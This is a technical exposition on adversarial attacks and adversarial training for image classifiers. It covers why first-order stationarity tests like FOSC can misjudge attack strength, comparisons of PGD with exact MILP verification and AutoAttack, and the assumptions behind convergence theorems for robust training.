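At δ = 0, where FGSM gets stuck, FOSC is zero although the value gap is at its largest. As δ increases from 0 to 0.5, FOSC rises even though the attack is improving. FOSC is the same at δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.95, but the value gap is ten times larger at 0.05. A rule that stops the attack when FOSC is below 0.1 would stop it at either point.

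Saddle points cause the same problem in higher dimensions. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) studies an idealized PGD that follows the gradient along a continuous path and slides along the boundary of S. The loss never falls along this path, but the path can end at a saddle point, where FOSC is zero even though the loss still rises in some directions.

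A limit on the curvature of the loss would turn FOSC into a bound on τ. Suppose the loss is smooth in δ with constant ℓ_δ. It can then exceed its linear approximation by at most ℓ_δ/2 times the squared distance moved. Two points in a box with d coordinates are at most 2ε√d apart, so

τ ≤ FOSC + 2ℓ_δ d ε².

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 coordinates, so with ε = 8/255 the last term is about 6ℓ_δ. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so the bound is of little use unless ℓ_δ is far below 1. For ReLU networks, ℓ_δ generally does not exist.

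#### A large FOSC near the maximum

FOSC can also be large when the attack has almost succeeded. For the loss 1 − |δ| with δ between −1 and 1, the point δ = 0.001 has a value gap of only 0.001, but the slope there is −1, so FOSC is 1.001. ReLUs can create sharp peaks like this one.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* presents an attack with a stopping test that can handle kinks. The test combines the gradients from several recent steps, so slopes of −1 and 1 on either side of a peak can cancel. The attack also reports how close it came to stationarity, so a user can identify runs that ended too early. As with FOSC, passing the test doesn't rule out a higher peak elsewhere.

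A fixed step size can keep FOSC high on a smooth loss too. If the loss is 1 − 50δ² with ε = 0.1, PGD with steps of 0.025 starting from δ = −0.01 alternates forever between −0.01 and 0.015. At 0.015 the value gap is only 0.011, but FOSC is 0.17.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that such cycles are common on trained networks. The cycles they observed were on the boundary of the box. For one CIFAR-10 image, PGD began alternating between two perturbations after 845 steps. Their method stops the attack once a perturbation recurs, because the same sequence must then repeat. On most of the networks they tested, this saved at least 40% of the gradient computations, and sometimes over 95%, without changing the measured accuracy. A recurrence proves that more steps of the same run would be useless, but not that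 the image is robust, because a smaller step or another starting point might still succeed.

### Why overconfidence looks like convergence

Overconfident models can have a tiny FOSC because their gradients nearly vanish. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain this using cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Its input gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores, where the correct class has weight p − 1 and every other class is weighted by its own probability. When p is close to 1, all these weights are close to zero.

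Multiplying all the scores by a large constant, as Raina and colleagues did with a text classifier, pushes p toward 1 on correctly classified images. For example, with two classes, one pixel and ε = 0.1, the correct class might lead by 2 − 30δ. The lead is 2 without an attack and −1 at δ = 0.1, so the attacker can change the predicted label. The table shows the effect of scaling the scores when the attack is still at δ = 0.

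| Scores multiplied by | FOSC at δ = 0 | Value gap at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.00000006 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 (after rounding) | 100 |

The three models give the same label at every δ, so they are equally vulnerable, but FOSC shrinks as the value gap grows. PGD still works at a scale of 10 because it uses only the gradient's sign, but a stopping rule based on FOSC would end the attack immediately. At a scale of 100, the gradient is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic, so it rounds to zero and PGD doesn't move.

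Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence on which one attack fell far short of the worst case. The network correctly labelled 81.30% of the unattacked images. AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered this only to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack ensemble lowered it to 40.22%. Almost all the coordinates of the cross-entropy gradient were zero. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before running ordinary PGD made that attack much more effective.

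The attacker can then test the resulting perturbations on the original model. Raina and colleagues did this with their overconfident DDi model, choosing the constant that best matched the model's confidence to its accuracy on held-out data. The DDi model's accuracy under TextFooler fell from 56.54% to 18.36%, almost the same as the ordinary model's.

Another remedy is to attack a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) subtracts the highest score among the other classes from the correct class's score, then divides by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The attack maximizes the negative of the ratio, which becomes positive once the model misclassifies the input. Training usually minimizes cross-entropy, so getting a lower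 bound on φ still requires computing the cross-entropy at the perturbation the attack finds.

### What 100,000 restarts can rule out

In Mądry and colleagues' restart experiment, PGD's final losses were very similar, even though its endpoints were far apart. The experiment used five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network.

The loss along a straight line between the endpoints of two PGD runs was highest at the ends and dipped by a constant factor in the middle, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. The perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. This suggests that PGD was finding many separate peaks of similar height, although a curved ridge could still connect them.

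PGD may miss a higher maximum of the loss from every random start. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a start succeeds only if it lies in the region from which PGD climbs to an adversarial example, called that example's basin of attraction. The chance that a random start succeeds therefore equals the fraction of the box of allowed perturbations that these basins fill.

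In high dimensions, even a wide basin can fill a tiny fraction of the box. Suppose a basin is a smaller box that spans 99% of the allowed range in every coordinate. With MNIST's 784 pixels, it fills 0.99^784, or about 0.04%, of the volume, and 100,000 random starts would hit it about 38 times. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates, it fills about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume, and 100,000 starts would almost certainly all miss it. Real basins have more complicated shapes, but the calculation shows how little random restarts can rule out for larger images.

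On the full MNIST test set, restarts did find adversarial examples that single runs had missed. With ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured these accuracies for their adversarially trained network:

| Steps per run | One run (%) | 20 restarts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 91.8 | 89.3 |

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that gradient-based attacks wouldn't find much better maxima than PGD does. Croce and Hein later attacked one of the Mądry group's MNIST networks with Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. It lowered accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for AutoPGD on cross-entropy. Gradient attacks can therefore miss adversarial examples that a simpler search finds, though this doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns only gradient attacks.

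### Comparing PGD with exact verification

Verification can determine whether any perturbation in S changes the label. Tjeng and colleagues do this for ReLU networks with mixed-integer linear programming, which solves linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. They first bound the input of every ReLU over the box. If the input is always positive or always negative, the ReLU behaves linearly there. They give each remaining ReLU a variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off.

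Suppose such a ReLU has input t between a negative number l and a positive number u. The verifier describes its output y with four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ ua, y ≤ t − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, these force y to equal t, and if a = 0, they force y to equal 0. The solver then searches the combinations of on and off. It returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists, unless it runs out of time.

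The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs, but a small box often leaves few ReLUs undecided. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, about 121 per image were undecided at ε = 0.1, and verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image.

The table compares PGD with the verified results. Some networks were trained with PGD and others to minimize a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The last column, calculated from the published error rates, gives the share of vulnerable images on which PGD failed. An image is vulnerable if the network labels it correctly without an attack but some allowed perturbation changes the label.

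| Data and training method | ε | Error under PGD (%) | Verified worst-case error (%) | Vulnerable images missed by PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 0.1 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 12 |
| MNIST, provable bound | 0.1 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 11 |
| MNIST, provable bound | 0.2 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 18 |
| MNIST, provable bound | 0.3 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 21 |
| MNIST, provable bound | 0.4 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10, provable bound | 8/255 | 76.52 | 77.29–77.60 | 18–23 |

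PGD missed some adversarial examples on every network. Among the four MNIST networks trained with a provable bound, which all have the same architecture, PGD missed a larger share when ε was larger. The CIFAR-10 result is a range because the solver reached its 1,200-second time limit on 0.31% of the images. On another MNIST network trained with PGD, the solver left 3% of the images undecided.

Tjeng and colleagues also looked at which examples PGD missed. PGD nearly always succeeded when a perturbation much smaller than ε could change the label, but its success rate dropped sharply when the smallest such perturbation was close to ε. In those cases the adversarial examples may lie in a small part of the box where the network only just gives the wrong label. If so, PGD could miss them and still come close to the maximum loss. But Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this weakness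 by training a network so that most of its adversarial examples lie close to the edge of the box, which would make it look robust to PGD when it isn't.

#### From labels to a bound on the value gap

A proof that the label can't change gives only a weak bound on the loss. With ten classes, the correct class must have a probability above 1/10, so its cross-entropy is below 2.3. A lower bound on the correct class's lead is more informative. If its score is at least m higher than every other score throughout the box, then

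φ(θ) ≤ log(1 + 9e^(−m))

for that example. With m = 3, the right side is 0.37. If an attack reached a loss of 0.30, its value gap is at most 0.07. The solver doesn't have to finish to provide such a bound. Tjeng and colleagues note that when it maximizes a quantity, it produces steadily tighter upper bounds, and each is valid if the search stops early.

Faster verifiers relax the problem by letting the on/off variables take any value between 0 and 1. Their bounds remain valid but can be loose. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) measures this looseness on ten MNIST images by bounding the smallest ε at which an adversarial example exists, using PGD for the upper bound and relaxed verification for the lower bound. On networks trained normally or with PGD, the upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound. If PGD found an adversarial example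 at ε = 0.1, for example, the verifier could rule out adversarial examples only up to an ε between 0.02 and 0.067.

Much of this difference probably comes from the verifier. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact radius for small networks with ordinary training, and it was more than twice the best relaxed lower bound in their comparison. Networks trained to be easy to verify have much tighter bounds. For one such MNIST network with ε = 0.3, Croce and Hein report a verified accuracy of at least 93.32%, while AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. AutoPGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 95.32%, which overestimates the network's robustness by between 1.36 and 2 percentage points.

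### How much do the strongest attacks add?

For larger networks, the usual check is to compare PGD with a stronger attack, but this gives only a lower bound on τ. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, using seven different step sizes. The loss levelled off each time, but AutoPGD reached a higher loss on all four networks. AutoPGD starts with large steps, and when progress slows, it halves them and restarts from the best perturbation found so far. Its higher losses show that an attack's loss can level off before reaching the maximum.

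AutoAttack combines AutoPGD on cross-entropy, AutoPGD on a version of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn, Square Attack, and a method that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components. For all but one, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

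Recent comparisons show smaller gaps for models known to withstand AutoAttack. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on twelve models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers that uses an ensemble of attacks. Accuracy under PGD was within 1 percentage point of the ranking's figure for four of the five models trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It was within 3 points for the CIFAR-10 models and within 7 for the models trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

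The results also depend on the attack's settings, a weakness that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still emphasizes. In Doldo and colleagues' tests with cross-entropy, no single attack was reliably the closest to the worst case. Fixed-step PGD was stronger on one CIFAR-10 model, where accuracy was 59.05% compared with 70.09% under AutoPGD, but AutoPGD was stronger on another, at 58.38% compared with 59.61%.

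One CIFAR-10 model appears in both studies. Its accuracy was 62.01% under 1,000-step PGD, 61.74% under AutoPGD on cross-entropy, 59.54% under AutoPGD on the targeted DLR loss, and 59.53% under the full ensemble. Most of the difference between PGD and the ensemble therefore seems to come from attacking a different loss and aiming at several wrong classes rather than from better step sizes.

Converting these accuracy differences into value gaps requires the loss on each image. When an attack changes the label, the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. If PGD failed on the same image and left the correct class with a probability of 0.8, its loss would be 0.22 and its value gap at least 0.47. But with ten classes, PGD could also fail while leaving the correct class with a probability of 0.4. Its loss would then be 0.92, which is already above 0.69,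 so the stronger attack's success would give no information about τ.

For the shared model, PGD missed about 2.5% of the test images. If the gap were 0.47 on each of these images, together they would add about 0.012 to the average value gap. The true average could be much larger, because even images on which both attacks gave the same result may have a higher loss somewhere in the box. The gaps during training may be larger still, because training attacks take far fewer than 1,000 steps.

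## When is a stationary attack enough for training to converge?

A stationary attack is enough if the loss has no stationary points in S apart from its maximum and a nearly stationary attack must be close to that maximum. Strong concavity in δ guarantees both. Wang and colleagues assume it to prove that training converges up to an error proportional to FOSC. But with cross-entropy, the loss of a ReLU network is never strongly concave in δ. Without strong concavity, training can settle where the robust loss is still steep, even if FOSC is zero at every step.

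### From FOSC to a convergence theorem

The theorem has three assumptions.

- The loss is smooth. The θ-gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance that θ moves and by at most L times the distance that δ moves. The δ-gradient also changes by at most L times the distance that θ moves.
- For every θ and every training example, the loss is strongly concave in δ on the whole of S, with constant μ.
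- The gradient on a random batch, computed at the exact maximizers, is correct on average and has variance at most σ².

Let Δ be the difference between the robust loss at the start and its minimum. If every attack ends with FOSC at most κ, then over T steps with a suitable constant learning rate,

average of E‖∇φ(θ_t)‖² ≤ 4σ√(ℓ_φΔ/T) + 2L²κ/μ, where ℓ_φ = ℓ + L²/μ.

The first term shrinks during training, and the second is a floor set by the attack. This is the corrected version of the theorem, and Wang and colleagues credit Jiaojiao Fan with finding a bug in their original proof.

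The corrected proof has three steps.

1. Let δ* be the maximizer and δ̂ the attack's endpoint. Writing down strong concavity at each of the two points and adding the inequalities gives μ‖δ* − δ̂‖² ≤ (δ* − δ̂) · ∇_δ g(θ, δ̂) + (δ̂ − δ*) · ∇_δ g(θ, δ*). The first product is at most κ, by the definition of FOSC. The second is at most zero, because no move within S raises the loss to first order from its maximum. The squared distance to the maximizer is therefore at most κ/μ.
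2. Since the θ-gradient changes by at most L times the distance that δ moves, the gradient that training uses is wrong by at most L√(κ/μ).
3. Strong concavity also makes φ smooth, with constant ℓ_φ, because the maximizer moves at most L/μ times as far as θ does. If the learning rate η is at most 1/ℓ_φ and the gradient is wrong by e, a step changes φ by at most −(η/2)‖∇φ‖² + (η/2)‖e‖². The robust loss therefore falls whenever its true gradient is longer than the error. Batch noise adds further terms, and summing over all steps gives the theorem.

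For example, if L = 2, μ = 0.5 and κ = 0.01, the attack ends within 0.14 of the maximizer and the gradient error is at most 0.28. The floor is 2 × 4 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.16, so the bound on the gradient's typical length tends to √0.16 = 0.4. If ℓ = 2 and both σ and Δ are 1, then ℓ_φ = 10, and the first term takes 6,250 steps to shrink to 0.16. The factor of 2 in the floor allows for large learning rates. As the learning rate tends to zero, the same proof gives a floor of L²κ/μ, or 0.08.

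The proof still works if κ is the average FOSC rather than the largest, so a few bad attacks do little harm. But a small average may be hard to reach. Late in Wang and colleagues' standard training on CIFAR-10, more than 70% of the FOSC distribution lay above 0.1, so the average was above 0.07. That would put the floor above 1.1 in the example.

#### The same argument on many machines

*Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* uses the same distance argument, also under strong concavity, for training spread over M machines. Each machine attacks its own batch of B examples and may compress its gradient to b bits per number before sending it. The bound on the average squared gradient has one term that shrinks like 1/√T over T steps and three that more steps do not reduce: a sampling error of order σ/√(MB), a compression error that falls as b grows, and an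 attack error.

This method also fixes the length of each layer's step, whatever the length of the gradient. Near a stationary point, the true gradient is short, so even a small error can turn the step in a wrong direction. The detailed bound therefore includes the sum of the absolute errors over all parameters, as well as the squared gradient error from Wang and colleagues' theorem. In that sum, an error of 0.01 in one parameter counts as 0.01 rather than 0.0001, before multiplying by constants that grow with the size of the network.

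### Plain concavity is enough for a weaker result

If the loss is concave in δ but not strongly concave, FOSC still bounds the value gap, because the loss never rises above its linear approximation at δ̂. The value-gap theorem from two sections earlier therefore applies with κ in place of τ, and its floor on the squared gradient of the Moreau envelope is 4ℓκ, or 0.08 in the example.

This floor doesn't depend on μ, whereas 2L²κ/μ grows without limit as μ tends to zero. This is because a nearly flat loss can have almost the same value at distant perturbations with completely different θ-gradients. In the earlier example g(θ, δ) = θδ, where φ(θ) = |θ|, the perturbation δ = −1 has a FOSC of 0.002 at θ = 0.001, but its θ-gradient is −1, while the gradient of φ is 1. Training then moves the wrong way, which does little harm so close to the minimum.

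### Do classifiers satisfy the assumption?

The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly concave in δ, which fails even for logistic regression. There the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin, the amount by which the score favours the correct class. This loss is convex in z, and z changes linearly with δ, so the loss is also convex in δ.

A FOSC of zero is still enough for this classifier. The slope in each pixel never changes sign, so FOSC is zero only when every pixel that affects the score is as far as allowed in the direction that raises the loss, which is the exact worst case. But when FOSC is small and positive, the value gap can be much larger. A convex loss never falls below its linear approximation, so FOSC is now a lower bound on the value gap. Suppose the attack stops at a margin of 5 when it could have reached 0. The slope with respect to z has size 0.0067, so FOSC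 is 0.033, but the value gap is 0.69, about twenty times larger.

Every ReLU network has the same problem. Between kinks, its class scores are affine functions of the input, and cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss is convex in δ within each such region. Every box, however small, contains part of such a region, so shrinking ε does not remove the convexity. This conflicts with the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that the inner problem becomes more concave as ε shrinks. A small ε can still help if it makes the loss almost linear across the box and no slope changes sign. One corner is then the only stationary point, as in logistic regression.

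This argument doesn't apply to networks with smooth activation functions, but smooth activations don't make the loss concave. On the segment between two points, a concave function never drops below the lower of its values at those points. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss does drop below that level between the endpoints of different PGD runs, so it wasn't concave on the networks they tested.

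Wang and colleagues justify strong concavity by citing work on robustness to changes in the data distribution, including *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017). *Distributed Adversarial Training* cites the same work, and *Amata* also assumes strong concavity in its convergence proof. But Sinha and colleagues obtain strong concavity by adding a penalty to the attacker's objective, which ordinary PGD training does not do.

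### Charging the attacker for distance

Sinha and colleagues drop the fixed limit on the perturbation and make the attacker pay for distance instead. With half the squared Euclidean distance as the cost and γ as the price, the loss on one example becomes

φ_γ(θ) = max of g(θ, δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖² over all δ.

If g is smooth in δ with constant ℓ_δ, its upward curvature is at most ℓ_δ. Subtracting the penalty lowers the curvature by γ. When γ is larger than ℓ_δ, the penalized objective is strongly concave in δ with constant γ − ℓ_δ, even if g is not concave. So one perturbation is best, and gradient ascent approaches it at a geometric rate.

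Their convergence theorem allows an inexact attack. If each attack comes within τ of the maximum of the penalized objective, then

average of E‖∇φ_γ(θ_t)‖² ≤ σ√(8ℓ_φΔ/T) + 2L²τ/(γ − ℓ_δ),

where φ_γ is now the average over the data, Δ is its initial excess over the minimum, and ℓ_φ = ℓ + L²/(γ − ℓ_δ). The floor has the same form as Wang and colleagues' floor, with the value gap in place of FOSC and γ − ℓ_δ in place of μ. With L = 2, a value gap of 0.01 and γ − ℓ_δ = 0.5, it is again 0.16.

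#### The price is a small perturbation

At the attacker's best perturbation, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the penalty, so ∇_δ g = γδ. If the input gradient has length at most G, the perturbation has length at most G/γ, which is less than G/ℓ_δ when the theorem applies. With G = 1 and ℓ_δ = 10, for example, the attacker never moves the image by more than 0.1 in Euclidean distance. By comparison, the usual CIFAR-10 box with ε = 8/255 contains perturbations up to 1.74 long.

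A smaller penalty γ allows larger perturbations, but strong concavity may fail once γ falls below ℓ_δ. Sinha and colleagues say their method then becomes a heuristic, like other forms of adversarial training. In their MNIST experiments, it matched or outperformed those methods against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones.

The penalty also gives an upper bound on the ordinary robust loss. No perturbation of length r or less can push the loss above φ_γ(θ) + γr²/2, because φ_γ(θ) is the maximum of the loss minus the penalty, and the penalty on such a perturbation is at most γr²/2. When γ exceeds ℓ_δ, gradient ascent can compute this bound to any desired accuracy. But covering the CIFAR-10 box requires r = 1.74, which adds 1.5γ to the bound. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the bound is of little use unless ℓ_δ and γ are both well below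 1.

For a ReLU network, no finite penalty weight is generally large enough to make the penalized objective strongly concave, because the slope can jump upward at a kink. Sinha and colleagues instead used a smoother activation, the ELU. On MNIST, they found that the penalized objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images at the end of training. This is encouraging, but the theorem needs strong concavity for every image and at every θ.

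### Allowing several maximizers

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition is weaker than strong concavity but still ensures that every stationary point is a maximum. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, uses it for inner problems without constraints. In the notation for a single example, it requires

½‖∇_δ g(θ, δ)‖² ≥ μ(φ(θ) − g(θ, δ)) for every δ.

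The left side is zero at a stationary point, so the value gap must be zero too. More generally, an attack that stops where the δ-gradient has length s has a value gap of at most s²/(2μ). With s = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, this bound is 0.01. The condition allows a flat ridge of equally good maximizers and doesn't require the loss to be concave. For example, −(δ² + 3 sin²δ) curves upward in places but has only one stationary point, its maximum at zero.

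Adversarial training doesn't fit this condition well. The worst perturbation often lies on the edge of the box of allowed perturbations, where the gradient isn't zero, and without the box there may be no maximum at all. In logistic regression, for example, the loss grows without bound as the attacker moves farther out. The condition also rules out local maxima lower than the global one and local minima between two maxima, because the gradient is zero at these points but the loss is below its maximum.

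#### A condition that holds only near the top

Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization*, allow constraints and make a weaker assumption about the loss. They assume a Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) condition, which bounds a power of the gap between the loss and its maximum by the slope. The condition needs to hold only where this gap is already small, and that region may shrink as θ approaches a stationary point.

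In the notation used for attacks, their example is g(θ, δ) = −θ² sin δ, with θ between 1 and 2 and δ between 0 and about 1.93. The maximum is 0, at δ = 0. The slope is zero at δ = π/2, where the loss is lowest, so a condition that must hold on the whole interval fails. The local condition holds because the loss there is far below the maximum.

However, an attack that starts to the right of π/2 climbs to the other end of the interval and stops at −0.93θ². The local condition does not cover this attack, so the search has to start at a high enough value. The condition can also fail when two peaks are nearly equal in height, as they often seem to be in trained networks, because the slope is zero at the top of the lower peak even though the value there is close to the maximum.

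### How many steps do these conditions save?

Stronger assumptions about the inner problem allow faster convergence. *A first-order method for nonconvex-strongly-concave constrained minimax optimization* (Lu and Mei, 2024) gives rates for strongly concave inner problems. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves that when the inner problem is only concave, a broad class of gradient methods can't beat the best known rates by more than a logarithmic factor.

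The table shows how the number of gradient computations grows as the tolerance e shrinks, omitting logarithms and most constants. In Ha's result, c is the condition number, the smoothness constant divided by μ.

| Work | Assumption about the inner problem | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Mei | Strongly concave, simple constraints | 1/e² | – |
| Lu and Mei | Strongly concave, general constraints | 1/e^3.5 | – |
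| Ha | PŁ condition, no constraints | c²/e² | c⁴/e⁴ |
| Wu and colleagues | Concave on a bounded set | 1/e³ | 1/e⁶ |
| Lu and Wang | Local KL condition, with constraints | 1/e² at best | – |

These results define tolerance differently, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. For example, Lu and Mei require small gradients in both θ and δ, while Wu and colleagues use the gradient of the Moreau envelope. But the exponents show how much the assumptions matter. Reducing e from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the computation by 100 at a rate of 1/e², and by a million at 1/e⁶.

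Lu and Wang's rate depends heavily on the power in the KL condition. If the power is 1/2, as in the PŁ condition, and the region where the condition holds has a fixed height, the computation required grows as 1/e². If the power is 3/4, their formula gives 1/e¹⁰.

Ha's rates are for stochastic gradient descent ascent, which takes one attack step for each training step and continues from the previous perturbation. Ha proves that this method can't achieve better rates if its step sizes never increase and stay in a fixed ratio. The attack steps must be larger than the training steps by a factor of order c², or roughly 10,000 when c = 100. If the ratio is of smaller order, the method can fail to find a stationary point, even with exact gradients. An alternative method, Smoothed-AGDA, needs only c/e² steps with exact gradients and c²/e⁴ with noisy ones.

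These rates don't apply directly to the usual training loop, because Ha's method keeps a single inner variable throughout instead of a separate perturbation for each example.

None of the five rows covers a general ReLU network. The first four assume properties that rule out separate peaks of different heights, and the fifth allows them only if the attack starts near the highest one. Wu and colleagues call strong concavity restrictive because many adversarial problems are concave but not strongly concave. Concavity itself is too strong an assumption for attacks on neural networks.

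### Proving that PGD itself succeeds

All these theorems assume something about how the loss depends on δ. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), Mianjy and Arora instead analysed PGD on a specific kind of network. Earlier convergence proofs for networks had assumed that the attack was optimal.

Their network sorts inputs into two classes and has one trained layer of N leaky ReLUs. A leaky ReLU outputs t when t is positive and αt when t is negative, with α at most 1. The output weights are fixed at a or −a. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε.

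Mianjy and Arora also change the loss that the attack uses. Training still minimizes log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin, but the attack maximizes the reflected loss, −log(1 + e^z). Both losses rise as the margin falls, so they have the same worst perturbations. But at a margin of 5, the slope of the usual loss has size 0.0067, while that of the reflected loss has size 0.993. Their version of PGD moves in proportion to the gradient instead of using only its sign, so the reflected loss gives much larger steps at this margin.

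For logistic regression, the reflected loss is also concave in δ, so FOSC is again an upper bound on the value gap. In the earlier example, where the attack stopped at a margin of 5 but could have reached 0, FOSC is now 4.97 and the value gap in the reflected loss is 4.31. The test therefore detects this unfinished attack, which it would almost have missed with the usual loss.

#### What the attack theorem guarantees

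Suppose some allowed perturbation makes the network wrong by a large enough amount. Let p* be the probability that the network gives the wrong class at this perturbation, and p̂ the probability at the perturbation PGD finds. After K attack steps of a small enough size η,

p* ≤ 2p̂ + 4ε²/(ηK).

Since p* is at least 1/2, p̂ is at least 1/4 minus a term that shrinks as K grows. PGD may therefore fail to change the label, but it can't leave the network very confident in the correct class.

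Mianjy and Arora combine this with an analysis of training. They assume that a flat boundary separates the two classes with a margin larger than ε. Training then reaches a small error under sufficiently strong attacks, for any number of hidden units and any bounded starting weights. The number of training steps grows as the attack radius approaches the margin. If the margin is 1, raising ε from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the number of steps by at least 25. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that a linear classifier would be enough for such data.

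#### How strong is "large enough"?

The theorem covers an attack only if it makes the network wrong by at least 2(1 − α)εa√N, after rescaling the trained weights to length 1. Moving the input by ε changes the rescaled output by at most εa√N. If α is below 1/2, the required error is larger than this change, so the network must already have mislabelled the unperturbed input. With a typical leaky ReLU, where α might be 0.01, the guarantee therefore doesn't cover inputs that the network mislabels only under attack.

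Choosing smaller output weights lowers the threshold but shrinks the network's output by the same factor, so it doesn't help. When α = 1, the network is linear, the threshold is zero, and the guarantee covers every attack that changes the label. The result is therefore strongest for linear networks, where the attack was already easy.

### How training fails with two peaks

A simple example shows what can happen without any of these conditions. Let θ be a single number, let δ lie between −1 and 1, and let

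g(θ, δ) = (θ − 1)² sin²(πδ) for δ ≤ 0,

g(θ, δ) = (θ + 1)² sin²(πδ) for δ ≥ 0.

The loss has one peak at δ = −0.5, with height (θ − 1)², and another at δ = 0.5, with height (θ + 1)². Between them it drops to zero at δ = 0. The robust loss is the larger of the two heights, so φ(θ) = (1 + |θ|)², which has its minimum of 1 at θ = 0.

Suppose the attack always starts at δ = −0.8 and takes small uphill steps until it reaches the first peak. The slope in δ is zero there, so FOSC is zero. The θ-gradient is 2(θ − 1), so training moves θ toward 1. The table shows a run that starts at the best possible θ and uses a learning rate of 0.1.

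| Step | θ | Loss the attack reaches | FOSC | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.640 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.107 | 0 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.012 | 0 | 3.58 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.0001 | 0 | 3.95 |

Training settles at θ = 1, where the loss under attack is zero but the robust loss is 4, with a slope of 4. The quantities one would normally monitor show no problem, since the training loss falls smoothly, the parameters settle, and the attack is stationary at every step. If Wang and colleagues' theorem applied with κ = 0, the gradient of φ would have to tend to zero.

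The loss in this example is smooth over any bounded range of θ, and there is no batch noise, so strong concavity is the only assumption that fails. Checking the curvature at the attack's endpoint wouldn't reveal the failure, because until θ reaches 1 the loss curves downward there, as it should at a maximum. The problem is on the other side of the valley, in a region the attack never reaches.

Random starts help here because the two peaks are equally wide, so half the attacks reach each one. The average θ-gradient is then 2θ, and θ hovers around the correct answer, 0. If 90% of the starting points led to the first peak instead, the average gradient would be zero at θ = 0.8, where the robust loss is 3.24. Training would then minimize an average of the two peaks' heights, weighted by how often the attack finds each peak, although φ depends only on the higher one.

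## Is there a method that converges without those assumptions?

No polynomial-time method can reach a stationary point of φ for every loss, unless P = NP. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that such methods can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions they can check. Whether the two classes are equal is an open question. Several methods converge without a concave loss or a near-exact attack, but they minimize something other than φ.

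### Finding the worst perturbation

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network, which means deciding whether some allowed input produces a given kind of output, is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm that always decided this correctly could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

A short construction shows why. In the logic problem 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and each of m clauses lists three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some assignment makes at least one literal true in every clause. Give each variable an input coordinate x_i between 0 and 1, where 1 means true, and write its negation as 1 − x_i. Let u_j be the sum of the three literals in clause j. The score is

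s(x) = Σ_j min(1, u_j) + m Σ_i (|2x_i − 1| − 1) − m + 1/2.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute this score, because min(1, u) = 1 − max(0, 1 − u) and |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). When every coordinate is 0 or 1, the first sum counts the satisfied clauses. The second sum penalizes values between 0 and 1 so heavily that rounding them never lowers the score. The highest score is therefore 1/2 if some assignment satisfies every clause, and at most −1/2 otherwise.

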